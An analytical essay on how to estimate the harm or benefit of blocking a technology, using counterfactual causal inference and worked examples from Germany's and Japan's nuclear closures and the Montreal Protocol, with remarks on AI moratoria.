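# Judging the harm of blocking a technology, and what it means for AI moratoria

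## How a decision is judged against events that did not happen

Critics of Germany's decision to shut its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident argue that the closures killed people, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and coal smoke shortens lives. Supporters of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying gases, argue that the ban saved people from skin cancer.

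The German argument concerns a benefit that people lost when their government gave up nuclear power, and the ozone argument concerns a disaster that never came. Nobody can observe a Germany that kept its reactors or a world where ozone-depleting gases stayed in use, so any figure for the deaths caused or prevented has to be an estimate.

Any decision to block, halt or reverse a technology raises the same difficulty, from the refusal of a new drug to a moratorium on artificial intelligence. A moratorium is a halt to an activity, imposed or voluntary, with or without an end date. To judge such a decision, people need a counterfactual, which is an account of what would have happened had the decision been different. People make a foregone-benefit claim when they argue that a restriction stopped a technology from saving lives or creating wealth, and an avoided-disaster claim when they argue that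 it prevented a harm.

### Two possible outcomes, one of them visible

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the problem an exact form, using a model that he credits to his fellow statistician Donald Rubin. The model begins with units, which may be patients, school classes, plots of land or, here, countries. Each unit can undergo one of two treatments, t or c. Let t stand for banning a technology, c for permitting it, and Y for the number of people who die in the country over the next twenty years. Every country u then has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), the deaths if it bans, and Y_c(u), the deaths if it permits. The effect of the ban on that country is the difference:

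Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

The difference is positive if the ban increased deaths and negative if it reduced them. But no country can both ban and permit a technology over the same twenty years, so its statisticians can count deaths under only one of the two policies. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The statistician Stef van Buuren illustrates it in *Problem of causal inference* with a patient, Joyce, who lives another four years on the standard treatment but would have lived only one year with a new surgery. Her doctors never learn how long she would have lived with the surgery, so they can't calculate its effect on her.

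Holland thought people can still learn about causes by making assumptions about the outcome they did not see, though he noted that such assumptions are usually untestable. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on is confident that the switch caused it because she assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. She would be less confident if the lamp had been flickering all evening. Medical researchers often estimate a treatment's average effect over a large population instead of its effect on each patient. They assign the treatment at random so that they can use the untreated group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the treated group without it.

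Nobody assigns bans to countries at random. The countries that restrict a technology may well have differed beforehand from the countries that permit it, and Holland's algebra shows where the error enters. If a ban has the same effect everywhere, the gap that an observer sees between the average outcomes of the two groups equals

true effect + (deaths the banning countries would have had without the ban − deaths in the permitting countries)

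Suppose that a ban raises yearly deaths by 2 per million. The countries that adopt it are generally cautious and would have had 10 deaths per million without it, so they have 12. The countries that allow the technology are generally less cautious and have 14. An observer who compares 12 with 14 will wrongly conclude that the ban saved lives. Holland also warned that even a correct average over many countries may be irrelevant to the one country whose decision people are debating.

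### Why blocked technologies are hard cases

These problems are manageable for many ordinary policies. When one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbours do not, economists can compare the states, and any effect on employment should appear within a few years. They usually have much less evidence for judging the effects of blocking a technology.

There may be few comparison jurisdictions, meaning places that kept using a technology while others restricted it, or the reverse. All countries share one ozone layer, for example, so none can serve as a separate comparison. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *this time is always different* that people who feared large changes have often blocked them in some big region for a time, and that this has "on average gone quite badly for those regions". He lists no cases, so readers cannot check the average. Even if he is right, his evidence exists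 only because other regions went ahead, and a worldwide halt to AI development would leave no such region.

The effects also compound. If a technology would have added a tenth of a percentage point to yearly economic growth, then after fifty years a country that blocked it would have had an economy about 5% larger with the technology. If the technology would have added half a point, the economy would have been about 28% larger. The estimated loss therefore depends on a difference of less than half a point in yearly growth, which nobody can measure in an economy that does not exist.

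Some evidence about a technology comes only from using it. Engineers, for example, learn how often reactors fail from running them. Hanson similarly argues that a pause on AI would teach little, because most of what people know about these systems comes from experience with them. The strength of this argument depends on what the pause covers, since researchers could keep studying existing systems while nobody trains larger ones. A complete ban, though, removes much of the evidence people might later use to judge it.

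Finally, people respond to a decision in ways that change its effects. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. With AI, the supply of computing power can keep growing while a laboratory waits. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a twelve-month pause lowers total risk if it starts early and raises it if it starts after about the thirteenth month. The counterfactual should also include people's responses. If governments had not signed an ozone treaty in 1987, some might have signed one in 1995 or acted alone.

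### The choice of baseline

Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The claim "the closures killed people" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says what the closures are being compared with. The baseline is the alternative future against which someone measures a harm or benefit, and more than one is usually available.

Five years after an imaginary country closes its reactors, coal smoke kills 800 people a year there. The harm the closure did in that year depends on the baseline.

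| Baseline | Deaths a year in the baseline | Harm of the closure |
|---|---|---|
| The year before the closure | 1,000 | −200 (a gain) |
| Reactors stay open; wind and solar grow as they did | 500 | +300 |
| Reactors stay open; investors build less wind and solar, because the need is smaller | 700 | +100 |
| The owners close the reactors anyway, to avoid repair costs | 800 | 0 |

A minister defending the closure will cite the first row, since deaths have fallen during her tenure, while a critic will cite the second, and both will have the arithmetic right. Against a baseline in which one of the reactors melted down, the closure would again count as a benefit. A complete account would have to include that future too, weighted by its probability.

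The first row is the weakest of the four because it assumes that the past would have continued. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that takes its main idea from the writer Lewis Anslow, describes a related error: people assume that if a technology stands still, society will too. Demand for electricity kept rising, so where opponents of nuclear power succeeded in delaying reactors, the post argues, the result was more coal, even though they had not campaigned for it. It reasons similarly that halting new AI development would not undo the disinformation and the pressure on jobs that existing systems already cause. The post concludes only that both paths carry risks and that people have to weigh them against each other. This is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that going ahead is safer.

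Real estimates also depend on the baseline. CTV News, in *International treaty signed in 1987 to save ozone layer*, reported a study that estimated the treaty would prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer among people born in the United States up to the end of this century, compared with a world with no controls on ozone-depleting gases. Compared with a world in which governments kept the original treaty but never tightened it, the same modelling gives about 230 million cases prevented.

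### Four substitutes for the missing future

No one can observe what would have happened under a different decision, so people substitute something they can observe or at least calculate. They mostly use comparison jurisdictions, before-and-after data, models of a known mechanism, or expert judgement. Each relies on an assumption that the available data cannot fully confirm.

An analyst who compares two countries assumes that both would have had the same outcome if both had permitted the technology, which Holland calls unit homogeneity. Laboratory scientists make this assumption plausible by preparing samples that look alike in every relevant respect, but an analyst can only search for countries that are already similar. The comparison also requires that the ban in one country did not affect the other. Germany's electricity imports violate that condition because a German decision led power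 stations abroad to generate more electricity.

Before-and-after data avoid the problem of finding a closely matched country, since the country serves as its own comparison. However, the method assumes temporal stability, meaning that the response would have been the same whenever anyone measured it. This is a safe assumption for a light switch but not for an economy over ten years, so analysts usually replace it with the milder assumption that some earlier trend would have continued. The method works best when the change is abrupt and the period is short, because little else has had time to happen. It works worst when effects are slow, as the benefits and dangers of a technology often are.

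When a mechanism is well understood, a model can estimate what would have happened without relying on a comparable case or a stable past trend. Atmospheric chemists know how chlorine destroys ozone, so they can calculate the state of an atmosphere that never existed, but they have to assume how much chlorine it would have contained. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* reviews modelling exercises, including one that assumed uncontrolled chlorine growth of 3% a year until 2065. Over the 78 years from the treaty's signing, growth at 3% a year multiplies a quantity by about ten, while growth at 2% multiplies it by less than five. The choice between 2% and 3% is a guess about what industry and governments would have done, and it affects the result as much as the chemistry does.

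Scientists can test part of such a model. According to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, ultraviolet readings from 17 ground stations agree with the run in which the treaty exists. This is good evidence for the model's physics, but only indirect evidence for the run without the treaty, which can't be checked against measurements. The test becomes less informative the further the imagined world departs from the real one. Julia Lee-Taylor, a co-author of the skin cancer study, told CTV News that ultraviolet radiation in the model triples by 2080 and that after this point the health calculations "start to break down", since people have never lived in such conditions. The model also assumes that no government would respond as ultraviolet radiation tripled, which is arguably a strong assumption about politics.

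When there is no twin to compare with, no useful past and no agreed mechanism, the remaining option is to ask people who have thought about the subject. This assumes that their experience applies to a situation none of them has met, and that they are all imagining the same situation. The second assumption often fails. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents were unsure what exactly it would ban, whether it would in practice require a wider halt to AI, and whether China would take part. Some doubted that it would improve conditions much, and some feared that a temporary halt would become permanent and block valuable developments. Experts who disagree about such a moratorium may be forecasting different moratoria, and averaging their answers would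 hide this.

### What quiet years can show

Usually nothing goes wrong after a ban, and a short calculation shows that this is only weak evidence for or against the ban. Critics take the calm as a sign that the danger was never serious, and defenders take it as a sign that the ban worked.

Suppose that a technology in unrestricted use carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%. If the risk is fifty times higher, at 5% a year, that chance is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Even when the danger is this severe and nobody does anything about it, a decade without a disaster is more likely than not.

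An observer can turn this into a degree of belief. If she starts out thinking the two risk levels equally probable and then sees ten quiet years of unrestricted use, she should put the probability of the lower risk at 0.990 ÷ (0.990 + 0.599), which is only 62%, up from 50%. It would take about sixty quiet years in total for the odds in favor of the lower risk to reach twenty to one.

Those figures are for years without a ban. If a ban works completely, ten quiet years are certain whatever the true risk level, so she stays at 50%. If the ban halves the risk, she moves to 56%. Quiet years after a ban are therefore very weak evidence that it was unnecessary, and no evidence if it was completely effective. They don't support the ban's defenders either, since a useless ban on a harmless technology would also be followed by quiet years.

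Countries that keep using a technology can provide much stronger evidence about its risk. If ten other countries use it for the same ten years, each with an independent risk of disaster of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance that none of them has a disaster is 90%. If the yearly risk is 5%, that chance is about 0.6%. A decade without a disaster in any of the ten would therefore favour the lower risk by roughly 150 to one. This comparison works for disasters that strike one place at a time, such as a reactor accident, but not for a disaster that would strike every country at once, which is the kind that people most fear from advanced AI. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If a technology becomes more powerful every year, the absence of a disaster under earlier versions is even weaker evidence about the risk from later ones.

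### Seen and unseen victims

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat gave the best-known account of why people misjudge such cases in *What is Seen and What is Not Seen* (1850). In his example, a boy breaks a window and his father pays a glazier six francs to replace it. Bystanders remark that accidents keep tradesmen in work. They see the glazier's earnings but overlook the shoemaker, who would otherwise have sold the father new shoes for the six francs. Without the accident, the father would have had both the window and the shoes.

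Opponents of restrictions often reason this way, with good cause. A patient who would have lived if a regulator had approved a drug sooner is in the shoemaker's position, and so is a business that nobody founded. But Bastiat could say exactly how much his shoemaker lost, because the six francs that went to the glazier would otherwise have gone to the shoemaker. The value of an unused technology cannot be calculated that way, so people who appeal to unseen losses have to estimate them. Bastiat also did not think the unseen loss always decides the matter. He wrote that if a country needs a hundred thousand soldiers for its security, he had no objection to paying for them. He objected to people who counted the payment itself as a gain.

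People tend to feel more for victims with names and faces, such as those killed in an accident, than for an equal number of deaths that appear only as a rise in the death rate, such as those from air pollution. The Washington Examiner article *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported an estimate by a group of economists, but nobody could have named any of the 1,100, because doctors can't tell which patients would have lived in cleaner air. A government that fears blame will therefore be more afraid of nuclear accidents than of coal pollution.

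The bias described so far favours restriction, but it can also work against it, because the people a ban saves are as invisible as the people it deprives. When a government prevents a disaster, the public sees the spending but not the disaster, and many people will infer that the money was wasted. This is known as the preparedness paradox, and the continuing argument over the Year 2000 computer bug is an example. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparedness, although it estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about fifteen dollars of later damage. It concluded that governments underinvest in prevention as a result.

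Floods and storms happen often enough for researchers to estimate the return on preparing for them. There is no such record for a disaster that has never happened, so anyone can use the preparedness paradox to defend a pointless precaution. The paradox explains why people may undervalue a ban that worked, but it doesn't help identify which bans worked.

### Judging by what people knew

Knowing exactly what would have happened without a ban would still not settle whether the ban was a good decision. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and banning it leads to 100 deaths a year from lost benefits. Over ten years, the ban would lead to 1,000 deaths but prevent about 10,000 on average, because it removes a roughly 1% chance of the disaster. On these figures, the ban is a good decision by a wide margin. Yet there is about a 99%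 chance that the disaster would not have happened in that decade even without the ban. In that case, a historian who knew this would correctly report that the ban had led to 1,000 deaths and saved nobody.

A decision can be judged by its outcome, meaning whether it left the world better or worse off, or by foresight, meaning whether it was reasonable given what the people who made it knew or could reasonably have found out. A decision to block a technology can be sound by foresight even if it turns out to have prevented a real benefit. A government can also ban something on a flimsy suspicion and prevent a catastrophe by luck. Much of the disagreement over past restrictions arises because one side is judging by outcome and the other by foresight.

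A large number of outcomes does help in judging foresight, because a long record shows whose fears tend to come true. Hanson uses history this way. He grants that each large change probably carried some risk of huge losses, but he wants concrete reasons to expect a particular change to be unusually bad before he will resist it. That is a fair demand, and the record is useful against people who predict disaster every time. It is less useful against rare disasters because, as with quiet years, a real risk can go a long time without causing one. If fifty large changes had each carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, the world would still have had about a one in three chance of avoiding catastrophe in all fifty.

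What people know also changes while a restriction is in force. A moratorium that was sensible in its first year may be indefensible in its tenth, when researchers have learned more and the alternatives have become cheaper or dirtier. Each renewal, even one that happens because nobody reviewed the moratorium, should be judged separately from the original decision, on the evidence available at the time.

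The German nuclear closures are an example of a decision judged by foresight. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. They did not base their verdict on the absence of a major accident at Germany's reactors, which proves little given the arithmetic above. They asked what policymakers would have had to believe for the closures to be worthwhile, and concluded that those policymakers must have greatly overestimated either the chance of a nuclear accident or its cost.

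## Germany and Japan: closing working nuclear plants after 2011

Germany is a well-measured case of a country giving up a technology it already used. Its reactors had run for decades, so we know they worked. Estimating the effect of closing them still requires guessing which coal plants would have stood idle if they had stayed open, how many wind farms investors would have built, and how likely a meltdown would have been.

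### Two plans that the government could have kept

In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder decided to close every German reactor by about 2022, and it banned new ones. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, which moved the last closure into the 2030s, but the extension lasted only a few months. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Four days later the German government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline, and they never restarted. Parliament voted in June to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three shut down on 15 April 2023 (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, *Nuclear phase-out*, 2025).

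The harm of Germany's 2011 decision depends on which earlier plan would have stayed in force without it. Under the 2010 plan, Germany would still have had working reactors in the 2030s. Under the 2000 plan, it would have closed them all by about 2022 anyway, so the 2011 decision mainly brought forward the closure of the oldest ones. Most estimates use neither plan and instead compare what happened with a scenario in which the closed reactors kept running.

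### What replaced the reactors

Germany's coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, even though nuclear output roughly halved, according to the 2019 working-paper version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. Over the same years, renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112 gigawatts, and Germany's net exports of electricity rose. Defenders of the closures can truthfully say that wind and solar power grew while the reactors shut. Critics claim that if Germany had built the same wind farms and kept the reactors, its coal plants would have run less.

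Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha first tested this claim by comparing hours with similar net demand (demand minus wind and solar output) in the twelve months before and after 15 March 2011. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatt-hours in an average hour. Hard coal output rose by 2 to 3 gigawatt-hours, gas by about 2, and lignite, a soft brown coal, by about 1 when demand was low. Because the closures were sudden and nobody can plan and build a power station within a year, this is good evidence that fossil fuels filled most of the gap at first. It is poor evidence of what filled the gap in 2015, because by then coal had become much cheaper relative to gas, some old plants had closed and new ones had opened.

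For the longer period, the authors used a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on roughly 4.5 million observations to predict what share of its capacity each power plant would use in a given hour. The inputs included demand, weather, fuel costs, the plant's efficiency and location, and the availability of other plants. They treated each point where power lines cross the German border as a plant so the model could also predict imports.

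They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017. The first run used actual conditions. For the second they put the closed reactors back, assumed that these would have produced 80% of their capacity on average, and subtracted that output from net demand. They left the other inputs unchanged. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of what the closures did:

| Source | Average yearly change caused by the closures |
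|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 TWh |
| Hard coal | +28.5 TWh |
| Net imports | +10.2 TWh |
| Gas | +8.3 TWh |

(A terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours. Germany's reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity before 2011.)

Hourly data for individual plants exist only from 2015, so Jarvis and colleagues trained the model on how plants behaved in 2015–2017, and both runs for 2010–2014 are predictions. On data held back from training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their yearly output. With no plant-level output to check the pre-2015 predictions against, they compared them with readings from air-quality monitors near each plant. Pollution rose with predicted output about as much as it did with measured output in the later years, which indirectly supports the model. They acknowledge that the method gives no ordinary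 margin of error.

### From coal smoke to deaths and dollars

To estimate deaths from the changes in electricity output, the authors first multiplied each plant's extra output by the pollution it emits per unit of fuel. They found that the closures had raised emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles by about 12%. They took their figures for the harm done by each tonne largely from *Last Gasp*, a 2018 report by the anti-coal campaign Europe Beyond Coal. That report covered only about a tenth of the plants in their data. For the others, they used the figure for the nearest plant it covered, which was on average 29 kilometres away.

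The result was about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The study valued each death at $7.9 million, an estimate based on what Germans will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, for a total of $8.7 billion. It added $1.8 billion for 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, $1.6 billion for more expensive fuel and imports, and $0.2 billion for illness. After subtracting $0.2 billion for the accidents and waste that the closures avoided, it put the net cost at $12.2 billion a year, or roughly $230 for every megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity lost.

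They also estimated the deaths in a second way. They used the air monitors to measure how much pollution rises near a plant when it runs more, and applied a formula to the people living within 20 kilometres of one, about 7.5% of the population:

extra deaths = people exposed × yearly death rate × (1 − 1/e^(ρ × rise in pollution))

Here ρ measures how strongly mortality responds to fine particles. In the European health study they relied on, 5 more micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air raise the death rate by 7%, which makes ρ about 0.0135 per microgram. Suppose that particles rise by half a microgram per cubic metre in a population of 6 million, where 1.1%, or 66,000 people, die in a normal year. The formula gives about 445 extra deaths. A modest error in ρ or in the pollution reading would change that total by a hundred or more.

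This second method produced mortality costs of $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at $7.9 million each. Jarvis and colleagues call the two results "remarkably consistent", although one is about twice the other. They prefer the larger because it includes more pollutants and people living farther away. That is reasonable, since smoke from a tall chimney travels well beyond 20 kilometres, but the familiar figure of 1,100 deaths is the higher of the paper's two estimates.

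### Why the published estimate is lower

The version published in a journal in 2022 gives a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The earlier estimate of $12.2 billion was worth €10.8 billion at the average 2017 exchange rate of about $1.13 to the euro. The top of the new range is about a quarter below that estimate, and the bottom is more than 70% below.

Part of the reason lies in the electricity model. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, writes that the published study covers 2010 to 2019, two years more than before, and that its results hold even after allowing for faster investment in renewables because of the closures. The estimated rise in carbon dioxide also fell slightly, from 13% to 11%. These changes look too small to explain the whole drop. The 2019 paper contains enough detail to show how far each assumption moves the total:

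| Change to the 2019 estimate | Net cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $12.2 billion |
| The closures caused investors to add 30 TWh of renewable output by 2017 | $10.4 billion |
| Accidents and waste cost ten times as much | $10.4 billion |
| Deaths estimated from air monitors | $7.8 billion |
| Each death valued at $3 million | $6.4 billion |
| Air monitors and $3 million per death | about $5 billion |

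The paper gives the totals for renewables and for the lower value of a death; the others are calculated by subtracting components. Choices about how to count and value deaths change the total by $4 billion to $7 billion, while the question about renewables changes it by less than $2 billion. Using a different study of air pollution could halve the total without any change to the electricity model. Two of the health choices together bring the estimate to about €4.5 billion, which is inside the published range, so much of the width of that range probably also comes from the health figures.

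However, all of these totals are positive. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) accepted that the working paper might overstate the costs and understate the gains, but argued that the gap between them was too wide for the closures to make sense on technical and economic grounds.

### The accident that the closures may have prevented

Closing a reactor mainly reduces the chance of a disaster. To value that benefit, Jarvis and colleagues used published estimates that accidents and waste together cost between €1 and €4 per megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity. At $3 per megawatt-hour, the closures would save $0.2 billion a year, and at $30, which is far above the usual estimates, they would save $2 billion.

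Those averages depend on an assumed accident rate, which opponents of nuclear power dispute. We can avoid that dispute by calculating a break-even probability, which is how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to be worth their cost. The authors assumed that without the phase-out each reactor would have closed ten years later, which spreads the loss over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. At $12 billion a year, the closures cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate they found of the damage from Fukushima was $750 billion. The closures therefore break even if Germany would otherwise have had a one in three chance of an accident that damaging during those years.

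It is easier to test other assumptions with yearly figures:

break-even chance per year = yearly cost of the closures ÷ damage from one accident

| Yearly cost of the closures | Damage from one accident | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $330 billion (lowest Fukushima estimate) | 3.6% |
| $12 billion | $750 billion (highest Fukushima estimate) | 1.6% |
| $3.4 billion (bottom of the 2022 range) | $750 billion | 0.45% |
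| $3.4 billion | $7.5 trillion | 0.045% |

For comparison, the working paper cites a statistical study of nuclear accidents by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who put the chance of an event at least as large as Fukushima somewhere in the world at 50% over 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4% of the world's reactors in 2011. If its reactors were as dangerous as the average, the chance of such an accident in Germany was between about 0.02% and 0.05% a year, or at most 1% over the 21 years. With the 2019 cost and the highest Fukushima estimate, the risk would have to be at least 35 times greater than that to justify the closures. With the lowest 2022 cost, it would have to be about ten times greater.

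Defenders of the closures can dispute this calculation. It measures the harm from Fukushima as a financial burden, but the harm from the closures mostly as the value of human lives. Much of Fukushima's fallout went out to sea, and an accident near a large German city could be worse. The authors think German reactors were almost certainly safer than average, but many people believed the same of Japanese reactors before 2011. There is also a case for accepting more harm than accidents would cause on average to avoid a catastrophe, as householders pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

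Other corrections weaken the case for the closures. Germany kept nine reactors running after 2011, and the waste from past decades needs storage regardless, so the closures removed only part of the danger. The last row of the table shows roughly what someone must assume to defend them: the lowest published cost, an accident ten times as expensive as the highest estimate for Fukushima, and an accident rate at the upper end of the cited range. Someone could hold all three views, but a government that relied on them in 2011 should have been able to explain why it held them.

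### Renewables and the later years

The model holds wind and solar output at its actual level in both runs. But Germans might have built less wind and solar if reactors had still supplied a quarter of their electricity. If so, some of Germany's clean power today is a benefit of the closures.

Jarvis and colleagues' only direct evidence that the closures led to more renewable power was a change in the official target. In 2010 the government planned for renewables to supply at least 30% of electricity by 2020, and after the 2011 decision it raised this to 35%. They credited the whole difference, about 30 TWh a year by 2017, to the closures, and this assumption produced the $10.4 billion in the earlier table. They regard this as an upper limit, partly because Germany paid renewable producers a guaranteed price, so the higher market prices that followed the closures gave investors little extra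 reason to build. This reasoning leaves out politics. German support for renewables and opposition to nuclear power grew out of the same movement, and a government that kept the reactors might also have weakened the guaranteed prices, a possibility that no model of power plants can confirm or rule out.

Coal also becomes less likely to replace the lost nuclear power as the years pass. The break-even calculation assumes $12 billion of harm in every year to 2032, as if a megawatt-hour lost in 2030 did as much harm as one lost in 2012. As the grid gains wind power and loses coal, cleaner sources will replace a closed reactor's output for much of the day. The flat rate may understate the amount of electricity lost, since it covers about 1,100 TWh and ten more years from all seventeen reactors would have yielded about 1,400. But the harm from each lost megawatt-hour should fall, and the authors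 had no data for the later years.

Loiacono and colleagues followed emissions up to 2023 with a different method, called synthetic control. They built an artificial Germany as a weighted average of other countries that used nuclear power, choosing the weights so that its emissions per person matched real Germany's before 2011. The average is 52% Czechia, 31% the Netherlands and 11% France, with small shares of Sweden and Spain. After 2011, real Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the artificial one. The gap started to narrow in 2017 and had almost closed by 2021. Loiacono and colleagues conclude that the closures raised emissions for some years and that the growth of renewables then cancelled the effect.

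This is the most serious challenge to the idea of a large and permanent harm. A related test showed 0.51 extra tonnes per person a year from 2011 to 2017. For a population of about 81 million, that is roughly 42 million tonnes a year, close to the 36 million that Jarvis and colleagues calculated from power plants. Two unrelated methods therefore give fairly similar results for the early years, and the disagreement is about what came afterwards.

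The method has its own weaknesses. It counts emissions from cars and boilers as well as power stations. When the authors split the early increase in that related test by fuel, only the increase from oil was statistically significant, and oil produces very little of Germany's electricity. Germany also imports electricity from France and Czechia, two of the countries in the mixture, which makes the comparison less reliable. If Czech plants burned more coal to export electricity, the artificial Germany's emissions would be too high and the effect of the closures would look smaller than it was. The authors also describe a rival synthetic-control study, by Renuart and Li, that used data up to 2019 and found no sign of the effect fading.

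Even if the gap did close, the reactors might still have been useful in 2023. Real Germany caught up with its twin by building renewables faster than its neighbours did. If it would have built them anyway, keeping the reactors as well would have put it ahead of the twin, and the closures were still doing harm in 2023. But if it built them because of the closures, most of that harm had gone by then. The synthetic control cannot distinguish these two cases, so it leaves open the same question about renewables as the power-plant model.

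### Larger and smaller death tolls

Other estimates of the deaths differ widely. In the preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) calculated that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by keeping its reactors. That is about 480 deaths a year over the twelve years to 2023, less than half the 2019 working paper's figure and close to its lower, monitor-based estimate. They also calculated that fossil fuels would have supplied 27% of German electricity, instead of the 47% reported for 2023. This difference of 20 percentage points is nearly as large as nuclear power's entire former share, so in their counterfactual the reactors seem to displace fossil fuels almost one for one, with little change in renewables or trade.

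The highest estimates come from WePlanet, an organisation that campaigns for nuclear power. Its report *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* attributes an estimated 24,000 premature deaths to the extra coal burned because of the closures, while another edition puts the toll at nearly 20,000. For comparison, *Health Impacts of Germany's Proposed Coal Power Plant Emissions Limits*, by the air pollution research organisation CREA, projects 26,000 deaths from all German coal plants between 2022 and 2038. Germany burned much more coal in the 2010s than it will in the 2030s, so both totals could be right. Still, WePlanet's higher figure would mean that the extra coal killed nearly as many people as the entire fleet is projected to kill over 17 years.

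Some evidence also suggests that the academic estimates are too high. *Environmental Burden of Disease due to Emissions of Hard Coal- and Lignite-Fired Power Plants* (Liebig-Gonglach, Neunhäuserer and colleagues, 2023) modelled how pollution from German coal plants spread in 2015 and which diseases it caused. Across the whole fleet, people in Germany lost about 14,300 years of life that year to fine particles and about 19,400 to nitrogen dioxide. These figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some of the loss. In the 2019 working paper, fossil-fuel plants cause $65 billion of mortality costs a year, or about 8,200 deaths at $7.9 million each. For the two studies to agree, each victim would have lost only about two years of life. Researchers usually put the loss per death from air pollution at several times that, so the working paper's total looks high.

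Liebig-Gonglach and colleagues' estimate is lower partly because they left out people in neighbouring countries, summer ozone, heavy metals and any disease for which the evidence was only moderate, and they call their result an underestimate. But if the fleet as a whole did several times less harm than Jarvis and colleagues assumed, so did the portion that replaced the reactors. This evidence suggests a range from perhaps two hundred deaths a year to somewhat over a thousand. Even two hundred a year for a decade would far exceed the number of people whom radiation from German reactors is known to have killed, although that comparison leaves out any accident that might have happened if the reactors had kept running.

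### Japan: prices and cold weather

Japan lost some of its reactors in the accident. Operators stopped the others for inspections and could not restart them while regulators rewrote the safety rules. Kharecha and Sato (2019) note that nuclear output fell for different reasons in Germany and Japan, though anti-nuclear opinion was a major factor in both.

The best-known estimate of the harm in Japan concerns deaths from cold rather than smoke. It comes from *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi. As Jarvis and colleagues summarise the findings, the loss of nuclear power raised electricity prices, people responded by using less energy, and deaths during very cold weather rose substantially as a result. Many Japanese homes rely on electric heating, and cold strains the heart and lungs, especially in old people.

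The same chain of effects would be much weaker in Germany. The closures raised wholesale electricity prices by 3.9%, according to the 2019 working paper, and wholesale prices made up only about a quarter of what German households paid, so their bills would have risen by roughly 1%. Restricting the same technology can evidently cause harm through polluted air in one country and cold homes in another, so an analyst who looks for only one kind of harm will miss the other.

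Cold weather kills people every winter, so a count of winter deaths can't show whether higher electricity prices caused any of them. A better test compares equally cold periods before and after prices rose, preferably across regions where they rose by different amounts. If cold spells became deadlier after 2011, especially where electricity became most expensive, then price is a plausible cause. The effect would be small relative to total deaths, which were about 1.25 million a year in Japan in 2011 and 2012. If a tenth of those deaths occurred during very cold spells, and more expensive heating added 1% to that number, there would be about 1,250 extra deaths a year. That is a serious toll, but a bad influenza season could produce as large a change.

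The earthquake makes the comparison harder. It destroyed homes, displaced people and hurt the economy, all of which can raise winter mortality. The government also urged the public to save electricity, and some people will have turned down their heating from a sense of duty. If so, the shortage and the appeals, rather than higher prices, caused part of the fall in energy use and some of the deaths. These deaths may still be attributable to the halt, which caused much of the shortage, but cheaper electricity would not have prevented them. Prices would probably have risen somewhat even without the halt, because oil and gas were expensive in those years and Japan imports nearly all of its fuel.

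The baseline is also less clear for Japan than for Germany. Nobody could have restarted the wrecked reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. For the others, the realistic alternative was a shorter halt, with inspectors clearing the best-protected plants first. Against that baseline, only the deaths in the extra months count as harm from excessive caution. Some halt was easy to justify, because the accident had just shown that one Japanese plant was badly prepared for a tsunami, and others stood on the same coasts. The German government learned much less about its own reactors from a tsunami in the Pacific.

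An estimate based only on cold weather can also be too low, because it leaves out pollution from the fossil fuels that Japan burned in place of uranium. Pollution of this kind accounts for most of the German deaths. These errors run in opposite directions but may not cancel. The mechanism is well founded, but the number of deaths caused by the Japanese halt is less certain than the German figure, which is itself uncertain by a factor of several.

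### Judging 2011 from 2026

In 2026, during another energy crisis, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit from nuclear power a strategic mistake, but said it was irreversible. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who had sat in Merkel's cabinet when it made the decision, also called it a strategic mistake. Carsten Schneider, the environment minister in Merz's own government, disagreed.

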